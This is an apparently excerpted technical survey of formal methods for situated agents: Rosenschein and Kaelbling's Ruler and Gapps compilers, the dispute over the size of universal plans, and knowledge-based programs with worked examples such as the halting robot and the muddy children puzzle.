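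A drawback of a derived machine is that it tracks only the conditions its designer chose to compile, whereas a reasoner with a database can try to derive answers to questions that nobody foresaw. In *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, Kaelbling argued that symbolic representations are often inefficient and hard to keep correct, but she also identified cases in which they are the better choice.

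The practical evidence for Ruler is thin. Rosenschein reported that synthesis was tractable on several small examples that involved tracking objects and aggregating information about them, but he gave no circuit sizes or compilation times. He wrote that this style of programming still had to be shown to work on real problems, including visual perception and combining data from several sensors.

Vision was a particular difficulty. During the same project, Rosenschein, Kaelbling and their colleagues used the theory to characterise existing algorithms that recognise an object by matching features of a stored model to features of an image. They came to understand the logic of those algorithms better, but they did not find a way to compile a description of a less constrained scene into a circuit that would recognise what was in it.

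## How can an agent's actions be compiled from its goals?

A machine derived with Ruler tracks its surroundings but does not act on them. In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), Kaelbling and Rosenschein treated action as a separate design problem and divided the agent into a perception component and an action component. The perception component consists of the machine's initial state and update function, so it holds all the agent's memory. At each tick, the action component turns the perception component's output into commands for the motors and other effectors. Ruler was the language for perception, and a second language, Gapps, was for action.

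Rodney Brooks of MIT had proposed in 1985 to divide a robot by behaviour instead. One module might avoid obstacles and another might follow walls, each with the sensing and motor control it needs. Kaelbling and Rosenschein saw the appeal, because an engineer who works this way builds only the perception that some behaviour requires. But they objected that the resulting behaviours are too specific to recombine. If five behaviours depend on whether a door is open, each module may have to work it out separately, whereas a shared perception component would do it once.

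The split also means that an engineer who designs perception without knowing how the agent will act can prove less about each state. Kaelbling and Rosenschein thought this drawback was often worth accepting, because perception and action then need to share only the data structures that pass between them.

### Goals as information

An action component could be a function of information alone, but designers often find it easier to describe behaviour in terms of information and current goals. A goal that never changes is just the specification under another name. A goal that changes while the machine runs, such as the room a robot has just received orders to visit, needs a meaning of its own. Kaelbling and Rosenschein gave it one in terms of information. They assumed a single fixed top-level goal $N$, for "Nirvana", and defined

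$$G(x,p) = K(x,\, p \to N).$$

So $x$ has the goal $p$ when $x$ carries the information that $p$ is enough for $N$. For example, $N$ might be the delivery of a parcel. If a register's value guarantees that the parcel counts as delivered once the robot is in room 3, then that register has the goal "the robot is in room 3".

The rule for subgoals follows directly:

$$K(x,\, p \to q) \to \big(G(x,q) \to G(x,p)\big).$$

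Suppose $x$ carries the information that $p$ implies $q$, and has $q$ as a goal. Then $p \to q$ and $q \to N$ both hold at every point where $x$ has its present value. So $p \to N$ holds there too, and $p$ is also a goal. The distribution axiom for knowledge has the same form, except that information passes from $p$ to whatever $p$ implies, whereas goals pass from $q$ back to whatever implies $q$. This reversal is what Kaelbling and Rosenschein meant by calling goals and information dual.

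They illustrated the duality with a hungry agent that has a sandwich in the right drawer and an apple in the left. One variable carries all of this information, and a circuit computes from it a second variable that omits the apple. This loss of information can be described as forgetting that opening the left drawer would be a way to get food or, in terms of goals, as committing to opening the right one.

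Under this definition, every variable always has the false proposition as a goal, because a false proposition implies everything and so "false implies $N$" holds at every point. They mention this in a footnote and set it aside by considering only non-trivial goals, but some non-trivial goals are odd too. "The robot is in room 3 and the building is on fire" implies "the robot is in room 3", so by the subgoal rule the first is a goal whenever the second is. $G$ picks out conditions that would suffice for $N$, and the designer still has to choose which of them the agent should pursue.

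### Gapps

*Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) introduced Gapps as an alternative to classical planning. A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. The search can take more time than a robot has, and it relies on knowing in advance exactly what each action will do. A Gapps programmer instead writes a top-level goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones. The compiler turns these into a circuit, so the robot does not manipulate goals while it runs.

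There are three primitive kinds of goal:

- $do(a)$: perform the action $a$ now.
- $ach(p)$: bring about $p$ as soon as possible.
- $maint(p)$: if $p$ is true, keep it true for as long as possible.

An action is a list of values, one for each effector. In Kaelbling's example, the effectors are the left wheel, the right wheel and a speech output. An effector's value may be left open, written here as $*$, which means any value will do.

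To define what a correct program is, Gapps uses a relation between actions and goals: $a \rightsquigarrow G$, "$a$ leads to $G$". For a maintenance goal whose condition is already true, the action must guarantee that it will still be true at the next tick. For an achievement goal, the action need only be consistent with the condition's eventually becoming true. The relation must also have five formal properties, where $cond(p,q,r)$ means "$q$ if $p$ is true, otherwise $r$":

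$$
\begin{aligned}
&a \rightsquigarrow do(a)\\
&(a \rightsquigarrow G) \wedge (a \rightsquigarrow G') \Rightarrow a \rightsquigarrow (G \wedge G')\\
&(a \rightsquigarrow G) \vee (a \rightsquigarrow G') \Rightarrow a \rightsquigarrow (G \vee G')\\
&cond(p,\; a \rightsquigarrow G,\; a \rightsquigarrow G') \Rightarrow a \rightsquigarrow cond(p, G, G')\\
&(a \rightsquigarrow G) \wedge (G \to G') \Rightarrow a \rightsquigarrow G'
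\end{aligned}
$$

A goal-reduction rule, `(defgoalr G G')`, replaces a goal $G$ with a more specific goal $G'$ that implies $G$. By the fifth property, any action that leads to $G'$ also leads to $G$.

The compiler outputs a *program*, a finite set of condition-action pairs $(c_i, a_i)$. The conditions are small Rex circuits that output true or false. The compiler builds the program recursively from the structure of the goal.

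- For `do`, it makes one pair. The condition is "true", and the action has the required value in one field and leaves the others open.
- For `and`, it compiles both goals and combines every pair from one program with every pair from the other. Two actions merge if, in each field, they have the same value or at least one of them is open. The new condition consists of both old conditions and the test that the actions merge.
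- For `or`, it takes the union of the two programs.
- For `if`, it adds the test to every condition in the first program and the negation of the test to every condition in the second, and then takes the union.
- For `not`, it moves the negation inwards. "Not both" becomes "not one or not the other", not achieving $p$ becomes maintaining not-$p$, and not maintaining $p$ becomes achieving not-$p$. A negated `do` gives the empty program, because the compiler would otherwise have to list every other value the field could take.
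- For `ach` and `maint`, it finds every reduction rule that matches the goal, compiles the right-hand side of each, and takes the union.

The resulting circuit tests the conditions in a fixed order and outputs the action for the first one that is true. If none is true, it outputs an error action to alert the programmer.

A program *weakly satisfies* a goal $G$ if $c_i \to (a_i \rightsquigarrow G)$ for every pair, meaning that any action it supplies leads to $G$. It *strongly satisfies* $G$ if, in addition, at least one condition is true in every situation. The compiler guarantees only weak satisfaction. Kaelbling and Rosenschein say they have shown this but print no proof. The proof is presumably an induction on the structure of the goal, since the five properties match the cases almost one for one. In the `and` case, for example, a merged action is one that both original pairs allow, so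 it leads to each goal separately and, by the second property, to both together.

Weak satisfaction is easy to achieve, since the empty program weakly satisfies every goal, much as a register that always holds "no information" never holds anything false. The guarantee also depends on the reduction rules, which the compiler does not check. If a programmer writes a rule whose right-hand side does not imply the left, or tests a signal that does not guarantee what its name suggests, the compiler will produce a wrong program without reporting an error.

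### Combining commands

Suppose the goal is to set the left wheel to 200 and say "hello". The two `do` goals compile to

$$\{(true, (200, *, *))\} \quad\text{and}\quad \{(true, (*, *, \text{"hello"}))\}.$$

No field has two different values, so the actions merge:

$$\{(true, (200, *, \text{"hello"}))\}.$$

The robot can move and talk in the same tick, and the program strongly satisfies the goal. The program still doesn't specify the right wheel, and the compiler fills any unspecified field with an arbitrary value when it generates the circuit. A programmer who cares which way the robot turns therefore needs to specify both wheels.

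Now suppose the goal is to set the left wheel to both 200 and 0. The merged condition includes the test $200 = 0$, which is never true, so the program has no applicable action in any situation. The program weakly satisfies the goal, and the circuit outputs the error action at every tick.

Sensible goals can easily conflict in this way. In Kaelbling's example, a robot should fetch a hammer and a saw from different rooms. The program for each tool steers the robot towards that tool, so the two programs give conflicting wheel commands. The programmer can write a special rule for this pair of goals that sends the robot to the closer tool first, then has it keep hold of that tool while going for the other.

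Kaelbling also let programmers declare their own way of merging two values. In her example, one velocity points towards the destination and is proportional to its distance, and the other points away from the nearest obstacle and grows as the obstacle gets closer. The merged command is the average of the two. The argument for correctness no longer applies, because the average may be an action that neither original program allowed. If the obstacle is directly between the robot and its destination, the two velocities cancel out at some distance and the robot stops. She suggested a safer version that merges two velocities only if they lie in the same half-plane.

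Kaelbling found Gapps very useful for writing navigation programs for SRI's mobile robot, partly because she could implement and test each piece of behaviour separately, though she gave no measurements. Bonasso also used Gapps and Rex on robots in 1991.

### The robot and the block in the corner

Since weak satisfaction allows a program to have no action in some situations, the programmer needs a way to say what should happen then. A `prio` goal lists several goals in order, and the circuit uses the first whose program has an applicable action. A `prio-and` goal does this with a conjunction, dropping the last member each time. Kaelbling and Rosenschein illustrate it with a robot that can push blocks and talk:

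```
(prio-and (maint not-crashed)
          (ach (in block1 room3))
          (maint humans-not-bothered))
```

The compiler tries all three goals together, then the first two, then only the first. It reduces the goals using simple rules. Any action that keeps the robot from touching a wall maintains `not-crashed`. The robot can get the block into room 3 by pushing it or by asking a human to carry it. Any action with an empty string in the speech field maintains `humans-not-bothered`.

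| Situation | All three goals | First two goals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block in the open | push silently | not needed | the robot pushes the block |
| Block in a corner | no action | ask a human | the robot asks for help |
| A human has moved the block out | push silently | not needed | the robot pushes again |

With the block in a corner, the robot can't get behind it without touching the wall, so pushing does not merge with `not-crashed`. Asking for help puts words in the speech field, and these do not merge with the empty string. The full conjunction therefore has no applicable action. If its last member is dropped, the robot can ask for help. Once the block is out of the corner, the condition for pushing silently is true again and comes first in the order, so the robot goes back to pushing without being instructed.

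If the building is empty, the robot will keep asking for help indefinitely. This is still correct by the definition of "leads to", because somebody may yet arrive.

### Correct programs that make no progress

A simpler program has the same defect. Suppose the goal is $ach$(the robot is in room 3), and the program has a single pair, which tells the robot to stand still in every situation. At every tick, standing still for that tick is consistent with getting to room 3 later, so the program strongly satisfies the goal even though the robot never moves. Kaelbling and Rosenschein acknowledged that the definition might seem too weak. They would have liked to require that the action make progress, but found this hard to formalise for all domains at once. Their compiler works with any definition that has the five properties, so they left the programmer to adopt a stronger one for a particular domain.

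Read strictly, the weak definition does not have all five properties. For example, a robot may have enough charge to reach room 1 or room 2, but not both. If waiting for a tick uses no charge, it is consistent with eventually reaching room 1 and with eventually reaching room 2, so it leads to each goal under the weak definition. By the second property, waiting then leads to reaching both rooms. But reaching both is impossible, so it implies every goal, and by the fifth property waiting leads to every goal. Without a stronger definition, the proof of correctness means little for achievement goals.

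One remedy is to give the goal a deadline. Kaelbling and Rosenschein thought that goals of the form "achieve $p$ before $q$" were the typical case, since few agents want something no matter how long it takes. They compiled such goals using *regression*. The regression of $p$ through an action is the weakest condition under which performing the action will bring about $p$. A general reduction rule works backwards from $p$ through possible actions, up to a depth limit. They applied it to three blocks, with the goal of having $a$ on $b$ and $b$ on $c$ before time 2. If $b$ is on $c$, and $a$ and $b$ both have clear tops, the compiled program lets the robot put $a$ on $b$. At time 0 it also lets the robot put $a$ on the table, since there is still time to move $a$ onto $b$ afterwards. At time 1 it no longer allows this. The deadline therefore forces progress, provided that the actions have their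 described effects, but the program has no action for arrangements that would take more than two moves.

Allowing only actions that begin a valid plan does not guarantee that an agent will reach its goal. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) gives a small example with two facts, $p$ and $q$, and three operations, which make $p$ true, make $q$ true and make $q$ false. The goal is $p$. When $q$ is true, the planner returns a plan to make $q$ false and then make $p$ true. When $q$ is false, it returns a plan to make $q$ true and then make $p$ true. Both plans would work, but an agent that consults the planner again after each first step will switch $q$ on and off forever and never make $p$ true.

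The problem disappears if the agent uses shortest plans. If the shortest plan from the present state has $k$ steps, then after its first step the shortest remaining plan has $k-1$, so the agent reaches the goal in $k$ steps. This argument depends on having a description of what the actions do and on nobody else interfering.

According to Prokopenko's *On Situated Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, in 1996 Chitta Baral and Tran Cao Son further developed the idea of an action leading to a goal by connecting reactive robot control with a theory of action, which is a logical description of what actions do and when they are possible. One can then prove that reactive rules are correct with respect to the theory, and sometimes derive the rules from it. Prokopenko worked along similar lines for teams of simulated footballers. For deterministic domains without constraints between facts, he translated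 a theory of action into condition-action rules. He stated that the translation is sound, meaning that the values in the resulting system agree with the theory, though this does not guarantee that the team will score.

### How large is a complete plan?

A program that strongly satisfies its goal has an action for every situation. Marcel Schoppers had proposed such *universal plans* in 1987, though in his version the user describes the available operations and a planner works out the reactions. Kaelbling thought his plans were too large for practical domains. Matthew Ginsberg extended the complaint to a group of researchers that included Rosenschein and Kaelbling.

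Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), argued by counting. Suppose an agent has $n$ sensors that each read 0 or 1, every combination of readings is possible, and there are $a$ actuators that can each be on or off. There are $2^n$ situations and $2^a$ possible responses to each, so the number of universal plans is

$$(2^a)^{2^n}.$$

A circuit with $g$ gates has 16 possible types for each two-input gate. It also has $2g + a$ places that need a signal, and each can take it from any of the $g$ gates or $n$ sensors. So there are at most

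$$16^g (g+n)^{2g+a}$$

such circuits. If every plan is to have a circuit, the second number must be at least as large as the first. With one actuator, this requires about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40. The counts grow so steeply that almost every plan needs nearly as many gates as the worst one. Settling for approximately correct actions does not help much, since even a circuit that only decides whether to act at all faces the same count.

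In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, published in the same issue of *AI Magazine*, Chapman (1989) replied that the same reasoning would rule out vision, because vision would need circuits whose size grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The argument applies to arbitrary functions, but useful functions are not arbitrary. A machine with some memory can also need far fewer gates than one without.

Chapman backed this up with a program called Blockhead, which copies a stack of blocks. Ginsberg had given the example of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than $9!$ situations. Chapman ran Blockhead on a problem with 45 blocks and about $10^{56}$ configurations. The program's central circuit has 152 gates. Blockhead keeps a few visual markers, moves them from block to block, and tests only what lies under them, instead of modelling the whole scene. To reach a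 buried block, for instance, it moves a marker to the top of the pile, puts the top block on the table and repeats, regardless of the letters on the blocks it removes.

The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which in this program read the positions of the blocks directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had earlier remarked that Rosenschein and Kaelbling's perception component could do arbitrary computation, including planning, and deliver a signal that amounts to "take action 1 now", so a small action component would prove little. This objection largely does not apply to Blockhead, because its visual operations are general, such as "find a block with this label", and do no planning. The example seems to show that the number of situations is a poor guide to the size of the circuit.

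Schoppers defended his plans in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), which described them as stored reactions that use memory to save time, and argued for using more memory than Ginsberg would. His *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994) rejected the assumption that sensors are independent, and reported that the size of his plans for $N$ blocks grows only as $N^3$, although the number of states grows roughly as $N^N$. He attributed the slower growth to variables that the agent binds to particular blocks as it runs, which serve much the same purpose as Blockhead's markers.

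Ginsberg's claim was narrower than his title suggests. He disputed only that an agent could plan in advance for every situation, not that it could do so for all the reasonably likely contingencies. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), he distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for some situations.

Jonsson and Bäckström later used complexity theory to give a firmer answer than counting could. They considered universal plans that reach the goal from every state where it is reachable. They proved that, for some families of planning problems, the size of such a plan and its running time per step cannot both grow only polynomially with the size of the problem unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists think it does not.

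The proof turns logical formulas into planning problems. The agent can set each of $n$ variables to true or false once, and can mark a clause as satisfied when one of its variables has the right value. The starting state encodes a formula, and the agent can reach the goal exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. No plan takes more than $8n^3 + 2n$ steps. So anyone with a small, fast universal plan could test whether a formula is satisfiable by running the plan for that many steps and checking whether it reaches the goal. One compact plan would work for all formulas of a given size, and Karp and Lipton showed in 1982 that this would make the hierarchy collapse.

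Meeting only one of the two requirements is easy. A huge decision tree can answer quickly, and a small program can replan from scratch at every step if slow answers are acceptable. Schoppers's trade-off between time and memory is therefore real, and some problems have no good compromise between the two. Jonsson and Bäckström also cite a 1994 result by Bart Selman that small universal plans which always give the shortest solution are just as unlikely, even for stacking blocks. This does not conflict with Blockhead, which does not try to find the shortest solution.

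Gapps programs can also grow large, because conjoining a program of $m$ pairs with one of $n$ pairs gives up to $mn$ pairs. Ten goals with four pairs each could produce about a million pairs before simplification. But the programmer does not have to cover every situation, and can leave difficult ones to a planner that runs alongside the circuit.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein treated such a planner as part of perception. It does a little work at each tick and outputs "I don't have an answer yet" until it has found a plan. In their example, a robot has to be in a certain room by a certain time. If it knows a plan for getting there, it carries out the first step. If it has no plan, it drives toward the room when time is running short and otherwise sits still. The planner also has to monitor the conditions its plan depends on and start again if one becomes false. If the world changes quickly enough,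 the planner may never finish, and the robot then acts on its reactions alone.

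## What does a program mean when its actions depend on what the agent knows?

The conditions in a Gapps program are circuits, so the programmer must first find signals that guarantee what the robot needs to know. A *knowledge-based program* postpones that work. Its tests ask directly what the agent knows, and a designer or an algorithm later looks for an ordinary program that behaves the same way. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning about Knowledge*, gave such programs this form:

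```
case of
  if t1 and k1 do a1
  if t2 and k2 do a2
  ...
end case
```

Each `t` is an ordinary test on the agent's local state, each `a` is an action, and each `k` combines statements of the form "I know that $p$" with "and", "or" and "not". The proposition $p$ may concern the environment, the future or what other agents know. At every step the agent performs one of the actions whose tests are true, or does nothing if there is no such action.

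One of their examples is a sender that has to get a single bit to a receiver over a line that may lose messages. In the obvious ordinary program, the sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives, and the receiver, once it has the bit, keeps sending acknowledgements. The knowledge-based version has one rule for each:

- Sender: if you do not know that the receiver knows the bit, send it.
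- Receiver: if you know the bit, but do not know that the sender knows that you know it, send an acknowledgement.

If the line loses messages but eventually delivers any message sent often enough, these rules produce the same behaviour as the ordinary program. If the line always delivers immediately, the sender sends the bit once and the receiver never acknowledges it, because the sender already knows that it arrived. If the value of the bit is *common knowledge* from the start (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on), nobody sends anything, whereas the ordinary program sends messages in all three settings.

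This adaptability has an odd consequence, which Beverly Sanders raised as an objection. If an ordinary program meets a requirement from every state in a set of starting states, it still does when the designer rules some of them out. Knowledge-based programs can lose this property, called monotonicity. When the bit may be 0 or 1, the sender eventually sends it, but if the designer fixes the bit at 1, the receiver knows it from the start and the sender never sends it. In *A note on knowledge-based programs and specifications*, Halpern (2000) showed that monotonicity can be defined in two ways that are equivalent for ordinary programs. Knowledge-based programs satisfy one definition but not the other, and he argued that this failure is desirable. That seems right for the bit, because the message would have told the receiver nothing new.

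### Guess a program, then check it

A machine can evaluate an ordinary test by looking at its local state. A knowledge test also depends on the set of possible runs, since the agent knows $p$ when $p$ holds at every point in those runs with the same local state. But the possible runs depend on the agent's actions, which depend on the knowledge tests. Rosenschein faced the same circularity when he derived tracking machines, and handled it by overestimating what the finished machine might do. That is safe when a register only has to avoid false statements, but it is not enough here because the agent must act exactly when it has the knowledge.

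Fagin and colleagues avoid the loop by defining what it takes for a finished program to be a solution, without saying how to find one. Take any ordinary program $P$, which assigns actions to local states. Let it run in the environment and collect all the runs that can result. Call this system $\mathcal{I}(P)$. Now evaluate the knowledge tests of the knowledge-based program $Pg$ in that system, and write $Pg^{\mathcal{I}(P)}(\ell)$ for the actions they permit in local state $\ell$. Then $P$ is an *implementation* of $Pg$ if

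$$P(\ell) = Pg^{\mathcal{I}(P)}(\ell) \quad\text{for every local state } \ell \text{ that occurs in } \mathcal{I}(P).$$

With several agents, the equation has to hold for each of them. The definition is not circular, because the set of runs is fixed before any test is evaluated. But $P$ appears on both sides of the equation, so, like $x = f(x)$, it may have no solution, one solution or several. Two ordinary programs count as the same solution if they differ only in what they do at local states that never occur.

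A knowledge-based program is correct with respect to a requirement if every implementation of the program satisfies the requirement. It is therefore more like a specification than a program, and writing one may not determine what the machine will do.

### The robot that has to stop in time

Ronen Brafman, Jean-Claude Latombe, Yoram Moses and Yoav Shoham devised an example in which this matters for an ordinary task. A robot starts at position 0 on a track with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each step the environment either pushes it one position to the right or leaves it in place. Unless the robot halts, it will always eventually be pushed again. Its sensor gives its position with an error of at most 1. Its only action is to halt, after which it stays where it is. It must halt at position 2, 3 or 4.

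The natural program is "if you know that you are in the region, halt". Suppose that the robot's local state is just its current sensor reading. A reading of 3 means that the robot is at position 2, 3 or 4, so it knows that it is in the region. It doesn't know this with a reading of 2 or 4, because it could be at position 1 or 5 respectively, and both are outside the region. This suggests the ordinary program "halt if the reading is 3".

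That program is an implementation, but a robot running it can miss the region. For example, the robot may pass through positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with readings 0, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5. From position 5 onwards the sensor can never show 3, so the robot never halts.

Under the program "halt if the reading is 3 or more", the robot cannot halt too early, because the sensor always shows less than 3 before position 2. At position 4 the sensor must show 3, 4 or 5, and the robot halts on all of these, so it never reaches position 5. Since the pushes continue until the robot halts, it is certain to halt in the region.

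This program is an implementation too. Because the robot never gets past 4, the same readings now guarantee more:

| Reading | Possible positions if the robot halts only at 3 | Possible positions if it halts at 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4 or 5 | 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 4, 5 or 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 5, 6 or 7 | never occurs |

A robot that halts on readings of 4 and 5 is right to do so, because its halting on them is what ensures that they show it is in the region. If it ignored those readings, it could run past the region, and they would no longer show that it was inside. Both columns have the same sensor, track and knowledge-based program, and in each the robot halts exactly when it knows that it is in the region.

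Fagin and colleagues state that there are no other implementations and leave the short proof as an exercise. The robot can see a reading of 2 or less at position 0 or 1, so such a reading never tells it that it is in the region, and it must not halt. It must halt on 3. If it halts on 4 but not on 5, it can read 5 at position 4 and be pushed on to position 5, where it may read 4, so a reading of 4 does not guarantee that the robot is in the region. If it halts on 5 but not on 4, it can read 4 at position 4, move on and read 5 at position 5, so a reading of 5 does not guarantee it either. The robot therefore has to halt on both readings or on neither. If it halts on neither, it can reach every position beyond the region, so it must not halt on higher readings either.

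The knowledge-based program guarantees that the robot halts only inside the region, but not that it eventually halts, since one implementation may never halt. A cautious designer could easily end up with that worse implementation. If the designer follows Rosenschein and allows for a robot that never halts, only a reading of 3 guarantees that the robot is in the region. Recalculating the knowledge of a robot that halts on 3 gives the same answer, so repeating the calculation does not lead to the better program.

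*The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2016) discusses a weaker kind of specification. It permits an action only when the agent has the required knowledge, but does not require the agent to act whenever it has that knowledge. Such a specification always has an implementation, though the implementation may be useless. For the halting robot, it adds a third solution to the two above, in which the robot never halts.

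They also put a second robot on the track, so that what one robot knows depends on the other's program. Robot A starts at 0, moves right, and halts when it knows it is at position 2 or beyond. Robot B starts at 10 and moves left as long as it knows that its next step cannot lead to a collision, now or later. Neither can see the other. With perfect sensors, A halts at 2 and B comes as close as 3. If both sensors may be off by 1, A halts on its first reading of 3 or more, which may not come until position 4. B can then step safely only from position 6 or beyond. It needs a reading of at least 7 to know it is there, so it halts somewhere between 5 and 7. Part of the extra distance comes from the error in B's own sensor, and the rest comes from the error in A's sensor, which B never reads.

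### Instructions that defeat themselves

A much smaller system is enough to produce a program with no implementation. An agent can set a bit to 1 or do nothing. The bit starts at 0, nothing else affects it, and once it is 1 it stays 1. The agent observes nothing at all. Consider this program:

*If you know that the bit will eventually be 1, do nothing; otherwise set it to 1.*

Suppose an implementation sets the bit at some time. This world is deterministic, so there is only one run, and at every point of that run it is true that the bit will eventually be 1. The agent therefore knows this throughout and should never have set the bit. Suppose instead that the agent never sets the bit. Then the bit will never be 1, so the agent does not know that it eventually will be, and should have set it at the start. Both cases contradict the program, so it has no implementation.

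Exchanging the two actions gives a program with two implementations:

*If you know that the bit will eventually be 1, set it to 1; otherwise do nothing.*

An agent that never sets the bit follows this program, since it never knows that the bit will be 1. An agent that sets the bit at once also follows it, because it knows from the start that the bit will be 1. An agent that waits until time 3 does not follow it, because it already knew at time 0 that the bit would be 1 and should have acted then.

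The second program is adapted from one by Fagin and colleagues, whose agent, unlike the one here, can see the bit. The first closely resembles another of their programs. They read the program with two implementations as "if you know that you are going to act, act as soon as possible", which is a sensible demand but leaves open whether the agent acts. The program with no implementations is a demand that nobody could meet. It still counts as correct by their definition, because a program without implementations vacuously satisfies every requirement. A designer who proves that a knowledge-based program is correct therefore still has to show that it has an implementation.

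A similar program that doesn't refer to the future can also have no implementation. Suppose the bit starts at 0 and the agent follows "if you know that the bit is 0, set it to 1; otherwise do nothing". The agent has no clock or memory, so its local state is always the same. If it sets the bit, that local state occurs both when the bit is 0 and when it is 1, so the agent never knows that the bit is 0 and should do nothing. If it does nothing, the bit is always 0, so the agent knows this and should set the bit.

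Giving the agent a clock fixes this. At time 0 the agent knows that the bit is 0 and sets it. From time 1 on, it knows that the bit is 1 and does nothing. A clock does not help with the two programs about what will eventually happen. In those arguments, the statement about the future is either true at every point of the run or false at every point, so what the agent remembers makes no difference.

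### One step at a time

Under a mild condition on the environment, a knowledge-based program has exactly one implementation if its tests don't refer to time and its semantics are *synchronous*, meaning that an agent's local state always determines the time. Clock semantics and synchronous perfect recall both meet this requirement. An agent that acts in every round and remembers its actions also meets it, because it can count them.

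The proof builds the runs forward from time 0, when the only possible states are the initial ones. Because the agents know the time, they consider only initial states possible, so the initial states determine everything they know. That knowledge determines their actions, and the actions determine which states are possible at time 1. The same step leads from time 1 to time 2, and so on. The construction involves no choices, so it produces an implementation, and any two implementations must agree at every time.

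Here is the construction for the halting robot with a clock:

| Time | Possible positions | Readings on which the robot halts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | none |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 and later | 0 to 4 | 3, 4 or 5 |

At time 3 the robot can have moved at most three positions, so a reading of 4 must mean position 3, and the robot knows that it is in the region. At time 4 the highest possible position is 4, and every reading there makes the robot halt, so position 5 never enters the table. The only implementation is therefore to halt on a reading of 3 or more, and the program that can run past the region is no longer an implementation. The robot halts on the same readings as before and does not need to consult the clock, which matters only in working out what the robot knows.

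Without a clock, the construction gets stuck at time 3. To decide whether a reading of 4 guarantees that the robot is in the region, we need to know whether the robot will ever read 4 at position 5. That can't happen before time 5, and whether it happens then or later depends on that same decision.

Fagin and colleagues turned this observation into a condition more general than synchrony. A system *provides witnesses* for a test "agent $i$ knows that $p$" if, whenever the test is false at time $m$, there is a point at time $m$ or earlier where $i$ has the same local state and $p$ is false. So by the time the construction has to evaluate the test, it has already produced a point that shows the test is false. A synchronous system always provides witnesses, because an agent can confuse the present point only with others at the same time. Some asynchronous systems do too, such as the sender and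 receiver on the lossy line, whose knowledge-based program has just one implementation even though neither of them has a clock.

The theorem requires that the tests contain no temporal operators, that the environment provide witnesses for the program, and that the environment be *non-excluding*. The last condition means that a restriction on whole runs must not rule out any finite history that the step-by-step construction has produced, because an earlier decision may have relied on that history as its witness. The rule that pushes never stop for good is harmless, since pushes can resume after any finite period without them. A rule that the sensor is never wrong twice in a row would break the condition if it were imposed on whole runs. The designer should instead build it into the environment's state, so that the construction respects it from the start.

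*Verified Synthesis of Knowledge-Based Programs in Finite Synchronous Environments* (Gammie, 2026) proves existence and uniqueness for synchronous semantics, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked every step of the proof. The development, which first appeared in 2011, also uses the halting robot, but here halting holds the robot for only one step, so it can be pushed on later if it does not halt again. This change makes the choice of semantics visible.

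A robot with only a clock may then halt at position 2 on a reading of 3. If it reads 2 at the next step, it no longer knows that it is in the region, so it doesn't halt and may be pushed to position 3. It still cannot leave the region, because every reading at position 4 makes it halt. A robot with perfect recall remembers the reading of 3, which it could only have had at position 2 or beyond. From then on it knows that it is in the region, and it halts at every later step.

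The same construction handles several agents who reason about each other. In the *muddy children* puzzle, some of a group of children have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows if they are muddy, and the children all answer at once. The knowledge-based program is "if you know whether you are muddy, answer yes; otherwise answer no".

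With three children there are eight combinations of clean and muddy foreheads, and the announcement removes the one in which all are clean. At the first question, a child who sees two clean foreheads knows their own is muddy and answers yes. If everybody answers no, this rules out the three combinations with exactly one muddy child, so a child who sees just one muddy forehead can answer yes at the second question. In general, a child who sees $k$ muddy foreheads answers no $k$ times and then yes.

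The "no" answers are informative only because the children follow the program. The first round of "no" answers rules out there being only one muddy child, because that child would have answered yes. The counting rule also depends on the starting conditions. If it is common knowledge that all the children are muddy, the knowledge-based program has them all answer yes to the first question, but children who count muddy foreheads would still answer no.

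### How hard is it to find out?

When the theorem doesn't apply, a designer may want an algorithm that decides whether a given program has an implementation. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1997), in *Knowledge-based programs*, worked out how hard it is to decide whether an implementation exists, and whether it is unique, in environments with finitely many states. Suppose the environment is given as an explicit list of states and transitions, the agents respond only to their current observations, and the tests do not mention time. Then deciding whether an implementation exists is *NP-complete*, which means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but every known algorithm for the problem takes exponential time in the worst case.

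Checking a candidate is easy because it is a table with an entry for each observation, and an algorithm can trace the reachable states and evaluate the tests in them. Finding a correct one is hard because programs for an agent with one bit and no memory can encode the problem of choosing truth values for variables so that every clause in a list is true.

The agent has a separate observation for each variable and each clause, and the environment can start in the part for any of them, with the bit at 0. At a variable, the agent follows "if you know that the bit is 0, do nothing; otherwise set it". Without a clock, this program has two implementations, so the variable counts as true if the agent sets the bit and false if it does not. At a clause, the agent follows the same program with the actions exchanged, which has no implementation on its own. But if the choice at a variable makes a clause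 true, the environment can move from that variable to that clause and arrive with the bit at 1. The agent at the clause then does not know that the bit is 0, so it does nothing, which is consistent with its program. The whole program therefore has an implementation exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies every clause.

If the tests may use linear temporal logic, which describes what happens along a single run, even checking a candidate is *PSPACE*-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

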